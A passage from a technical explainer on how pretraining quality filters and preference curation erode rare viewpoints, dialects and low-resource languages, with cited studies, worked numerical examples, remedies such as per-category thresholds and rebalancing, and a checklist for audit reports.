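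Annotators can only choose between the answers they are shown. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person chose between four answers to each of 20 requests, including some picked to represent opposite values. Preferences varied widely within every country. In English, almost all of the answers from the 21 models studied expressed secular and self-expression values, a range that covered only 41 percent of people's scores. The bias was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and some models' answers in Hindi shifted towards traditional and survival values.

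The researchers then tested whether a model could learn the missing values from preference data. They took prompts from PRISM, had GPT-4o pick whichever answer better expressed a given value, and trained models on its choices. With ordinary candidate answers, the fine-tuned models expressed the value better than the original model only about half the time, no better than chance. Drawing the candidates from 21 models didn't solve the problem. When a single model wrote deliberately varied candidates, the figure rose to between 70 and 90 percent. GPT-4o also judged the results, so these figures reflect its standard, and people who hold these values might be harder to satisfy.

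An auditor of preference data should therefore count the viewpoints among the candidates before counting those among the winners. Zhang and colleagues' Community Alignment dataset is useful for this. It has 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so an auditor can apply different voting rules to the same judgments and compare the results.

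### Training repeatedly on preferred outputs

Winning outputs often end up in the training data of later models. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, studied what happens when this repeats. In each round, a model generates K candidates, a person picks one with a probability proportional to exp(reward), and the developer trains the next model on the picks. When K is very large, each round multiplies an output's probability by exp(reward), then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. After t rounds, the result is the same as reinforcement learning with β = 1/t. Ten rounds would therefore turn the 60–40 preference for direct answers into 98 percent direct answers. Ferbach and colleagues prove that if the rounds continue, only the outputs with the highest reward remain.

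Even a slight preference is enough to narrow the range of values. Suppose 4 percent of a model's outputs express some view, and people choose an output without the view over one with it 55 percent of the time. The view's share falls to 0.5 percent after about 11 rounds of filtering with many candidates per round, or about 20 rounds with only two.

Adding original data in every round prevents the collapse. With two candidates, if half of each round's training data comes from a source where the view has its original 4 percent share, the view settles at about 3.6 percent. If only a tenth does, it settles at about 2.1 percent. Ferbach and colleagues also prove a limit on how far the model can drift from the original data for any reward, but only if curated outputs make up less than 1/K of the training mix, or less than a quarter for an image service that offers four pictures at a time.

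Filtering can remove a category even when the reward isn't based on category. In one experiment on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, Ferbach and colleagues rewarded images for how confidently a classifier recognised them, whatever the class. The shares of the classes grew more and more unequal over the rounds of training. When real photographs made up two-thirds of the training data, the shares stayed roughly equal.

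People's preferences may also drift towards what they see. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) adds this drift to the theory and shows that an early advantage can become permanent. In the paper's CIFAR-10 simulation, a starting preference for aeroplanes raised their share of the output from about 10 percent to over 95 percent in 20 rounds. A starting preference for cats made cats dominant instead. When 90 percent of the training images were real, the classes stayed close to equal with either starting preference.

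Wei and colleagues prove that enough real data always leads to the same final state. But at the settings in their experiments, their formula guarantees this only if curated outputs make up less than about one ten-billionth of the mix. The evidence for realistic mixtures therefore comes from their simulations, which use aeroplanes and cats, a rough stand-in for opinions.

The choice of real data also matters. In another run, Wei and colleagues aimed to keep each of four classes above 8 percent and assumed that images of those classes were expensive to collect. An even mix of real images met the target when it made up 80 percent of the training data, while a mix weighted towards the four classes met it at 33 percent and cost a third less.

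### Separating pretraining filters from later training

Ceron and colleagues come closest to linking the views in training data with those in models. They measured stances on eight policy issues in both, and the correlation averaged 0.88. It was 0.92 between the Olmo 3 base model and its main pretraining corpus, so the pattern seems to appear before post-training. However, the pretraining corpora also had an average correlation of 0.96 with one another. A model's stances would probably match those of a corpus it wasn't trained on almost as well, so we can't tell from the correlation which data had the effect.

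The same study provides limited evidence about the effect of filtering. Olmo 3's developers used a broad web collection for most of pretraining and a more heavily filtered mix for the last tenth of the computation. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by 1.77 to 1 in the broad collection and 1.66 to 1 in the filtered mix. The balance between these two large groups barely changed with stricter selection, but the second mix isn't simply a filtered copy of the first, and a left–right ratio doesn't measure the loss of rare views.

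Later training can change a model's stances quickly. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked models through post-training with 550 questions on 11 topics such as immigration and abortion. Fine-tuning a small Llama 3 model on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, raised its probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 0.38, and most of the change came in the first tenth of training. Subsequent training on standard preference data usually had less effect, because the preferred and rejected answers tended to take similar stances. Climate change was an exception, where two of the three preference-training methods raised support by 0.20 or more. The researchers also trained models on pairs of answers with opposite stances, written by another language model. On these pairs, direct preference optimization (DPO) raised support for immigration by 0.53. The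 paper leaves the separate effect of pretraining to future work.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, directly controlled the mix of views in the training data. They took US survey questions on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, gave different majority answers, and built 11 training sets in which one group's answers made up from 0 to 100 percent of the total, in steps of 10. On questions that the training covered, the models gave the larger group's answers even more often than those answers appeared in the data. Having the models reason before answering reduced this amplification.

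A second round of ordinary fine-tuning on a balanced set removed a model's leaning, but DPO on the same set left most of it. Smaller models trained on the first model's answers to unrelated tasks also acquired its leanings. Liu and colleagues represented each group by its majority answer, which removed any minority view within a group before training began.

*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) varied a pretraining filter, but to test whether removing discussions of AI from the pretraining text makes a model better behaved. Filtering added only marginally to the benefit of synthetic text about well-behaved AI, and this remained true after post-training.

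None of these studies isolates what a pretraining quality filter does to a model's values. An experiment to do so would need three pretraining sets of equal size from one pool: a random sample, the filtered data, and the filtered data with documents expressing chosen minority views restored to their original share. The researchers would train several models on each set, test them, give them all identical post-training, and test them again. They would also repeat the post-training with different data, such as ordinary instructions and a balanced set of survey answers.

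People who hold the views would judge whether each model explains them properly. If the models succeeded 60 percent of the time after a random cut and 40 percent after filtering, but post-training brought both to 55, the filter's effect would be temporary, at least for that skill. If the gap survived post-training but was absent in the models with the restored documents, losing those documents would be the likely cause. The researchers could also count how many fine-tuning examples each model needs to catch up, since a model might stop including a view in its default answers but relearn it easily.

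### Which minority views to keep

Critics of filtering see the removal of minority voices as a harm in itself. Stranisci and colleagues call it "epistemic erasure", and point out that guardrails often suppress mentions of the same groups a second time. Automated systems flagged some sentences that annotators would have kept, including one about audiences' hostility to a Black woman who sang about sex. A model that never learns from such sentences may know less about both the singer and the prejudice. But the two annotators were linguistics students who agreed only moderately with each other, so their answers don't establish what the groups themselves would want.

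One defence of this filtering is that some rare views are false or hateful. Ceron and colleagues argue for openness about training data rather than an equal balance of views, and note that giving every opinion the same room could extend to defending Nazism. This is a stronger argument against a model that promotes such views than against training one on text that contains them. Mohri and colleagues cite researchers who argue that pretraining on toxic text makes toxic behaviour easier to remove later, because the model represents it more clearly. If that is right, deleting the text could make a model harder to correct.

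Keeping more text about a group can also mean keeping more caricature. Deas and colleagues found that texts in C4 with features of African American dialect are often not by native speakers. If a filter kept more texts with these features, a model could learn to write like people imitating the dialect.

Some authors may also prefer to have their writing excluded. Kirk and colleagues contrast people who choose to give feedback with people who take part involuntarily because a web crawler collects their writing. Someone who wrote for a small community may not want a company's model to reproduce that community's way of speaking, in which case a retention rate of zero is the right result for that author.

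Measurement can narrow parts of this dispute. In the example about dying patients, suppose readers find that 3,000 of the 4,000 documents favouring the family harass doctors by name and the other 1,000 make an ordinary argument. If the filter kept 10 of the abusive documents and 40 of the others, it kept about 0.3 percent and 4 percent of them, compared with 10 percent of the whole pool. Most of the documents it removed were abusive, but it also kept the ordinary argument at less than half the overall rate. A developer who wants to exclude harassment could accept losing the abusive documents and still try to keep more of the others.

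The argument about caricature can also be tested. Researchers could train models with and without the extra texts, then ask members of the group which model portrays them better, without revealing which is which. They could also survey authors to find out how many object to the use of their work. These results would not settle whether one author's refusal should outweigh another's wish for representation, or whether a model should be able to explain a hateful position to someone trying to understand it.

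The right share for a view is also a matter of judgment, so whoever chooses a target has to defend it. The target for the family's right to decide could be 4 percent, its share of the pool, or 8 percent, its share of the survey. It could also be 33 percent, if all three positions deserve equal room. The retained set falls short of these targets by factors of 8, 16 and 67.

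## Setting a filter so that it keeps rare material

A developer who wants to keep more of a category can change the filter in several ways. Some require a label for every document and others require no labels, but all discard some of the text that the scorer rates highest.

### Softer and looser cuts

The simplest change is to sample documents by score instead of keeping everything above a cut-off. Sampling needs no categories, so it also protects rare material that nobody thought to list, but it keeps more low-scoring text. If scores follow a bell curve and the filter keeps a tenth of the pool, about 32 percent of the documents it keeps at a temperature of 2 score below the pool's average, while a cut-off would keep no documents below the average.

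In the QuRating experiments, sampling did at least as well as ranking on all four quality criteria. The gap was widest for required expertise, where sampling averaged 46.0 on ten benchmarks and ranking averaged 43.9, a point below random selection. Sampling takes no extra compute once the scores exist. Wettig and colleagues used the equivalent of 520 H100 GPU hours to score 260 billion tokens, and about 200 hours for each training run.

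A developer can also keep ranking documents but lower the cut-off. *Using Scaling Laws for Data Source Utility Estimation in Domain-Specific Pre-Training* (2025) tested this with a classifier for medical text. Training on only the highest-scoring documents worked worse than replaying earlier training data, which the paper attributes to a lack of diversity. A cut-off of 2.5 worked best among those from 2 to 5.

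The best cut-off also depends on compute. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an open-weight language model that uses 23 billion of its 501 billion parameters for each token. The company divided its English web text into 20 equal tiers by quality score and trained models of several sizes on the top few. Keeping three tiers worked best at the smallest scale and six at the largest. The final run was much longer than any of these tests, so Reflection AI kept nine tiers, or 45 percent of the tokens. Nine tiers is an extrapolation, but it fits Mohri and colleagues' finding that filtering helps less as compute grows.

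To keep this effect visible in its small tests, Reflection AI shrank each small model's dataset in proportion to its training tokens, so that the model trained on each source about as many times as the final model would. An auditor could use the same method to check for damage to rare categories before anyone pays for a long run.

A looser cut-off only partly helps a category that scores well below average. In the earlier example, the category's average was one standard deviation below the pool's. Keeping 45 percent of the pool instead of 10 percent raises that category's retention rate from 1.1 to 13 percent, but its selection ratio is still only 0.29.

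### Separate thresholds for each category

Ranking documents within each category and keeping the same fraction of each brings every selection ratio to 1. In the same example, this would lower the category's cut-off from 1.28 to 0.28 standard deviations above the pool's average.

Reflection AI wrote separate rules for different kinds of web page. It also tested standard rules, of the kind DeepMind wrote for Gopher, on the technical pages in its final dataset. The standard rules would have removed 80 to 88 percent of the tokens in each of three groups: mathematics, code, and other science and technology. That is about 1.8 trillion tokens, or 13 percent of the distinct text in the dataset.

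To find better rules, a language model scored several thousand random documents of each kind from 0 to 4. The developers then searched for simple rules with a high efficiency:

efficiency = (average score of kept text − average score of all text) / share of tokens removed

A random cut has an expected efficiency of 0. Before adopting each leading rule, the developers read what it would remove. Quality classifiers then filtered everything except the mathematics pages. The published token counts, in trillions, are enough to calculate retention rates.

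| Kind of page | Before rules and classifiers | After | Retention rate | Selection ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.552 | 0.303 | 55% | 3.0 |
| Code | 1.167 | 0.458 | 39% | 2.1 |
| Other science and technology | 3.992 | 2.291 | 57% | 3.1 |
| Other English | 46.956 | 6.691 | 14% | 0.77 |
| Total | 52.666 | 9.743 | 18% | 1 |

The categories that gained are the ones a company needs for a model that writes code and solves technical problems. Text in a dialect or from a minority viewpoint would be in "Other English", which has one set of rules. The table also leaves out non-English pages, so readers can't calculate their retention rate.

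A separate threshold is useful only if the scorer can tell good documents from bad ones within the category. *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025) reports on three classifiers for Arabic web text, two of which had high accuracy on one test set but an F1 score of 0 because they identified none of the good documents. When nearly all the test documents are poor, a classifier can get this result by rejecting everything. Before setting a threshold, an auditor should have readers rank a few dozen documents from the category and compare their ranking with the scorer's.

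### Guaranteed minimums

A developer can also require the filter to keep a minimum number of documents from each category, whatever their scores. This is the most direct protection for a category that would otherwise disappear, but it depends heavily on accurate labels. The filter in the earlier dialect-detector example kept 1,007 flagged texts, which would satisfy a minimum of 1,000, but only 8 of them were actually in the dialect.

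Spam can fill a minimum in the same way. If a category contains 500 real documents and 5,000 automatically generated ones, a random sample of 1,000 would include only about 91 real ones. The developer should remove spam and duplicates before applying the minimum, then check a sample by hand to estimate how many real documents the minimum has saved.

### Raising the share of rare categories

A model can also see rare documents more often than they occur in the data. A common rule gives a category with N_i items a share of training proportional to

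N_i^β

With β = 1 the shares stay as they are, and with β = 0 every category gets the same share. If one language has 10,000 hours of recordings and another has 100, their shares are in the ratio 100 to 1 at β = 1 and 10 to 1 at β = 0.5. *Omnilingual ASR* (2025), which describes speech recognition for more than 1,600 languages, tested several settings and found that making no adjustment was by far the worst for languages with little data. Equal shares gave the best results in a comparison that grouped languages by how much data they had.

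Wang and colleagues tested a larger share on the image–text collection WebLI-100B. They raised seven languages, which together made up 0.8 percent of the data, to 1 percent each, and filled the other 93 percent with the original mix. The table shows error rates for finding the right image for a caption, for the middle of their three model sizes after training on 100 billion examples. The third column is calculated from each language's share.

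| Language | Original share | Passes through the language's data at 1% | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Māori | 0.001% | 1,000 | 99.6% | 96.2% |
| Telugu | 0.036% | 28 | 83.0% | 80.2% |
| Swahili | 0.046% | 22 | 89.6% | 78.2% |
| Filipino | 0.111% | 9 | 83.7% | 74.9% |
| Bengali | 0.113% | 9 | 77.3% | 73.3% |
| Hebrew | 0.240% | 4 | 54.1% | 51.7% |
| Hindi | 0.267% | 4 | 80.0% | 79.2% |

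The error for these languages, averaged over image-to-caption and caption-to-image search, fell from 75.0 to 70.1 percent. The error rose slightly for the other languages, from 45.4 to 45.8 percent, and on standard Western-centric tests, from 26.9 to 27.6 percent. It fell slightly on the tests of cultural diversity, from 44.0 to 43.3 percent.

Rebalancing can make up for some lost data. A model trained on a rebalanced random tenth of the collection had an error of 72.0 percent on the seven languages, lower than the 75.0 percent from the full collection without rebalancing. A rebalanced hundredth gave 78.8 percent, so rebalancing did not make up for the larger cut.

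The limit is repetition. The number of passes through a category is

share of training × total training tokens / distinct tokens in the category

A thousand passes through the Māori pairs reduced the error by only about 3 points. Heavy repetition can harm language models. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) found that models overfit when a small collection of German, French or Swahili text took up a large share of training. Larger models began to overfit sooner but reached a lower minimum loss. Mohri and colleagues cite earlier work that found diminishing returns after about four passes, and Reflection AI repeated its best English web text only about twice.

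When a category is this scarce, adding related text may help more than repeating the same text further. *Mix, Don't Tune* (2026) trained models of 150 million to 1.43 billion parameters on limited Arabic text and found that adding English improved them more than tuning the training settings did. English text may improve a model's general skills, but it is unlikely to supply local facts or opinions that the Arabic text lacks.

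### Combining several scorers

The way a developer combines two scorers determines whether the second one protects a category. Suppose two filters each keep 10 percent of a pool and their selections are independent, but one keeps 1 percent of a dialect's texts and the other keeps 10 percent.

| Rule | Dialect's retention rate | Overall retention rate | Selection ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document must pass both filters | 0.1% | 1% | 0.10 |
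| Document must pass at least one | 10.9% | 19% | 0.57 |

If both filters kept only 1 percent of the dialect, the ratios would be 0.01 and 0.10. A second scorer therefore helps only if it has different biases and the developer keeps documents that either scorer rates highly. *Learning from the Best, Differently* (2025) similarly warns that combining correlated scores biases the total score and reduces diversity.

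Keeping more rare material may lower average performance only slightly. *GneissWeb* (2025) tested five ways to combine two classifiers with readability and tokenization filters whose thresholds varied by category. Each combination kept at least 10 trillion of FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens, and the average benchmark scores were all between 51.1 and 51.7. This suggests that a developer could choose among such rules partly by how they affect rare material. But mixing criteria doesn't necessarily beat using the best one alone. When Wettig and colleagues pooled the samples from their four criteria, the average score was 45.7, compared with 46.7 for educational value alone.

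### Selecting for diversity

Diversity-based methods choose documents that differ from those already selected. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* represents each document as a vector and splits it into components along the main directions of variation in the selected set. The document's leverage score is

Σ z_i² / (σ_i² + λ)

where z_i is the document's component in direction i, σ_i² is the share of the selected set's variation in that direction, and λ is a small constant. If 90 percent of the variation lies in one direction and 10 percent in another, a document pointing entirely along the first scores about 1.1 and one pointing along the second scores about 10. The method repeatedly adds the documents with the highest scores and recalculates.

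The tested models had 1.1 billion parameters and were trained on 60 billion tokens, either all from the web or 70 percent from the web and 30 percent from a code collection. The code in the mixed sets was selected using leverage scores. Language accuracy is the average of seven tests, and code loss is measured in bits per byte, where lower is better.

| Web text | Language, web only | Code loss, web only | Language, with code | Code loss, with code |
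|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCLM quality filter | 50.2% | 2.67 | 51.5% | 0.637 |
| Leverage scores | 48.9% | 2.56 | 49.9% | 0.625 |
| Random | 47.7% | 2.73 | 49.3% | 0.645 |

Combining quality-filtered web text with code selected for diversity gave the best language accuracy, while selecting both the text and the code by leverage scores gave the best code results. Quality-filtered text gave better code results than randomly selected text, with or without the added code, even though the paper describes the filter as causing a collapse in code-related content.

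Selecting 40 percent of a Common Crawl snapshot took about three hours on eight consumer GPUs, compared with 217 hours for an earlier diversity method. Garbled pages can also point in unusual directions, so this selection should come after basic cleaning, as it did in these experiments.

Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Spokes*, combine quality and diversity in one objective:

α × ln(average quality score) + (1 − α) × ln(G-Vendi score)

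Here α sets how much quality counts, as measured by the FineWeb-Edu classifier. The method gives every document a weight, adjusts the weights to raise the total, and keeps the documents with the largest weights. Lee and colleagues used it to select half of each of two datasets, then trained billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens. The table shows average scores on ten benchmarks.

| Selection | DCLM | FineWeb |
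|---|---|---|
| Random | 52.5 | 45.1 |
| Diversity only | 52.9 | 45.6 |
| Quality only | 53.0 | 44.6 |
| Both | 54.0 | 46.5 |

Adjusting the weights took about 8 H100 hours, not counting the time to calculate the gradients, compared with 576 for a training run. The differences on the ten benchmarks are small and come without margins of error. All ten are general tests in English, so they don't measure whether the method keeps rare categories.

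Gains from diversity can also disappear after further training. In *A Diversity Diet for a Healthier Model*, Estève, Servan and colleagues (2026) selected French sentences that increased the entropy of the vocabulary. They trained models with 200 million parameters on 150 to 400 million words of this text and compared them with models trained on random samples of about the same size. Neither kind of sample was clearly better when they fine-tuned the whole model for each of six tasks, but the diverse samples were clearly better on two tasks when they froze the model and trained only a small output layer. On one of these two, a test of understanding spoken requests, the model trained on the diverse sample scored 61.5 at 150 million words, against 51.9 for the random sample, but 59.1 against 60.3 at 400 million.

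Estève and colleagues replaced phone numbers, web addresses and similar strings with placeholders before measuring entropy. Otherwise, every new phone number would have counted as new vocabulary.

### A worked decision

Suppose a filter keeps 10 million of the 100 million documents left after spam removal, and the auditor has named five categories. Before looking at the results, the developer decides to act on any category that meets either of two conditions. The first is that the whole 95 percent interval for its selection ratio is below 0.5. At a ratio of 0.5, a model has to train for twice as long to train on as many examples of the category as it would after a random cut. The second is that fewer than 1,000 of its documents survive. The developer chose 1,000 because the model did much worse on a similar subject when the developer deleted documents below that number.

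| Category | Pool | Random cut | Kept by filter | Selection ratio | After remedy | New share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical case reports | 200,000 | 20,000 | 36,000 | 1.8 | 36,000 | 0.36% |
| A dialect | 100,000 | 10,000 | 1,500 | 0.15 | 10,000 | 0.10% |
| Beekeeping | 50,000 | 5,000 | 4,000 | 0.8 | 4,000 | 0.04% |
| Village histories | 2,000 | 200 | 40 | 0.2 | 1,000 | 0.01% |
| Shop listings | 5,000,000 | 500,000 | 50,000 | 0.1 | 50,000 | 0.50% |
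| Everything else | 94,648,000 | 9,464,800 | 9,908,460 | 1.05 | 9,899,000 | 98.99% |

Medical reports and beekeeping need no action. Shop listings have the lowest ratio, but readers find that the dropped pages are mostly lists of product names, so the developer accepts the loss and records the reason.

Of 400 genuine dialect documents, 6 survived the filter, which gives an estimated retention rate of 1.5 percent. The interval runs from 0.7 to 3.2 percent, so the selection ratio is at most 0.32. Readers find that the scorer ranks dialect texts sensibly against each other, so a separate threshold for the dialect is suitable. A random cut would keep 10,000 genuine documents, and the filter has to admit 8,500 more to match it. In a check, 80 percent of the newly admitted documents were genuine, so the filter has to admit 8,500 / 0.8 = 10,625 additional documents in total.

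Matching the random cut would save only 200 village histories, so the developer sets a minimum of 1,000 instead and adds 960 hand-checked ones. To keep the total at 10 million, the filter then drops the 11,585 lowest-scoring documents from everything else, about 0.1 percent of the retained set. Everything else also includes the 2,125 wrongly flagged texts.

Giving both categories 1 percent of training would be a mistake here, because filling the dialect's share would take every document in the pool, however poor, and each village history would appear 50 times in one pass through the training data.

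The remedy protects only the subjects the auditor listed, and it takes space from the other 99 percent, which may contain rare subjects that nobody listed. To guard against such omissions, the developer could reserve 1 percent of the retained set for a random draw from the 90 million dropped documents. If the filter had removed all 10,000 documents in a category, the draw would restore about 11 of them. Reserving 10 percent would restore about 111 but displace a million documents with higher scores.

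### What an audit report should state

*CuraWeb* (2026) shows how the mix of web topics changes at each filtering stage. Its rules removed about 10 percent of the data, and the shares of major categories such as shopping and the arts fell by only 0.2 to 0.7 percent. Reports like this also need counts for each rare category.

A single filtering run may not be reliable either. *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) found that a language model's results depended on the random seed used to choose the quality classifier's training examples. An auditor should repeat the filtering with several seeds.

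For others to check an audit, its report should state:

- where the pool came from, which filters had already run on it, and whether the counts are of documents or tokens
- the scorer's version, prompt or reference examples, its cut-off or temperature, and all random seeds
- how the auditor defined the categories, who chose them and why, and whether this was before seeing the results
- the labelling method, with hand-checked error rates for both the pool and the retained set
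- each category's count in the pool, in the retained set and in a random cut, with intervals, after every stage
- the Hill numbers of orders 0, 1 and 2, and the coverage of any samples
- the triggers for action, and the reason for each loss the developer accepted
- how many documents each remedy added, how often the model repeats them, and what they displaced
- the size and training length of any test models, with results for each category as well as the average
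- the identifiers and scores of a random sample of dropped documents, so that other people can count categories the auditor didn't think of
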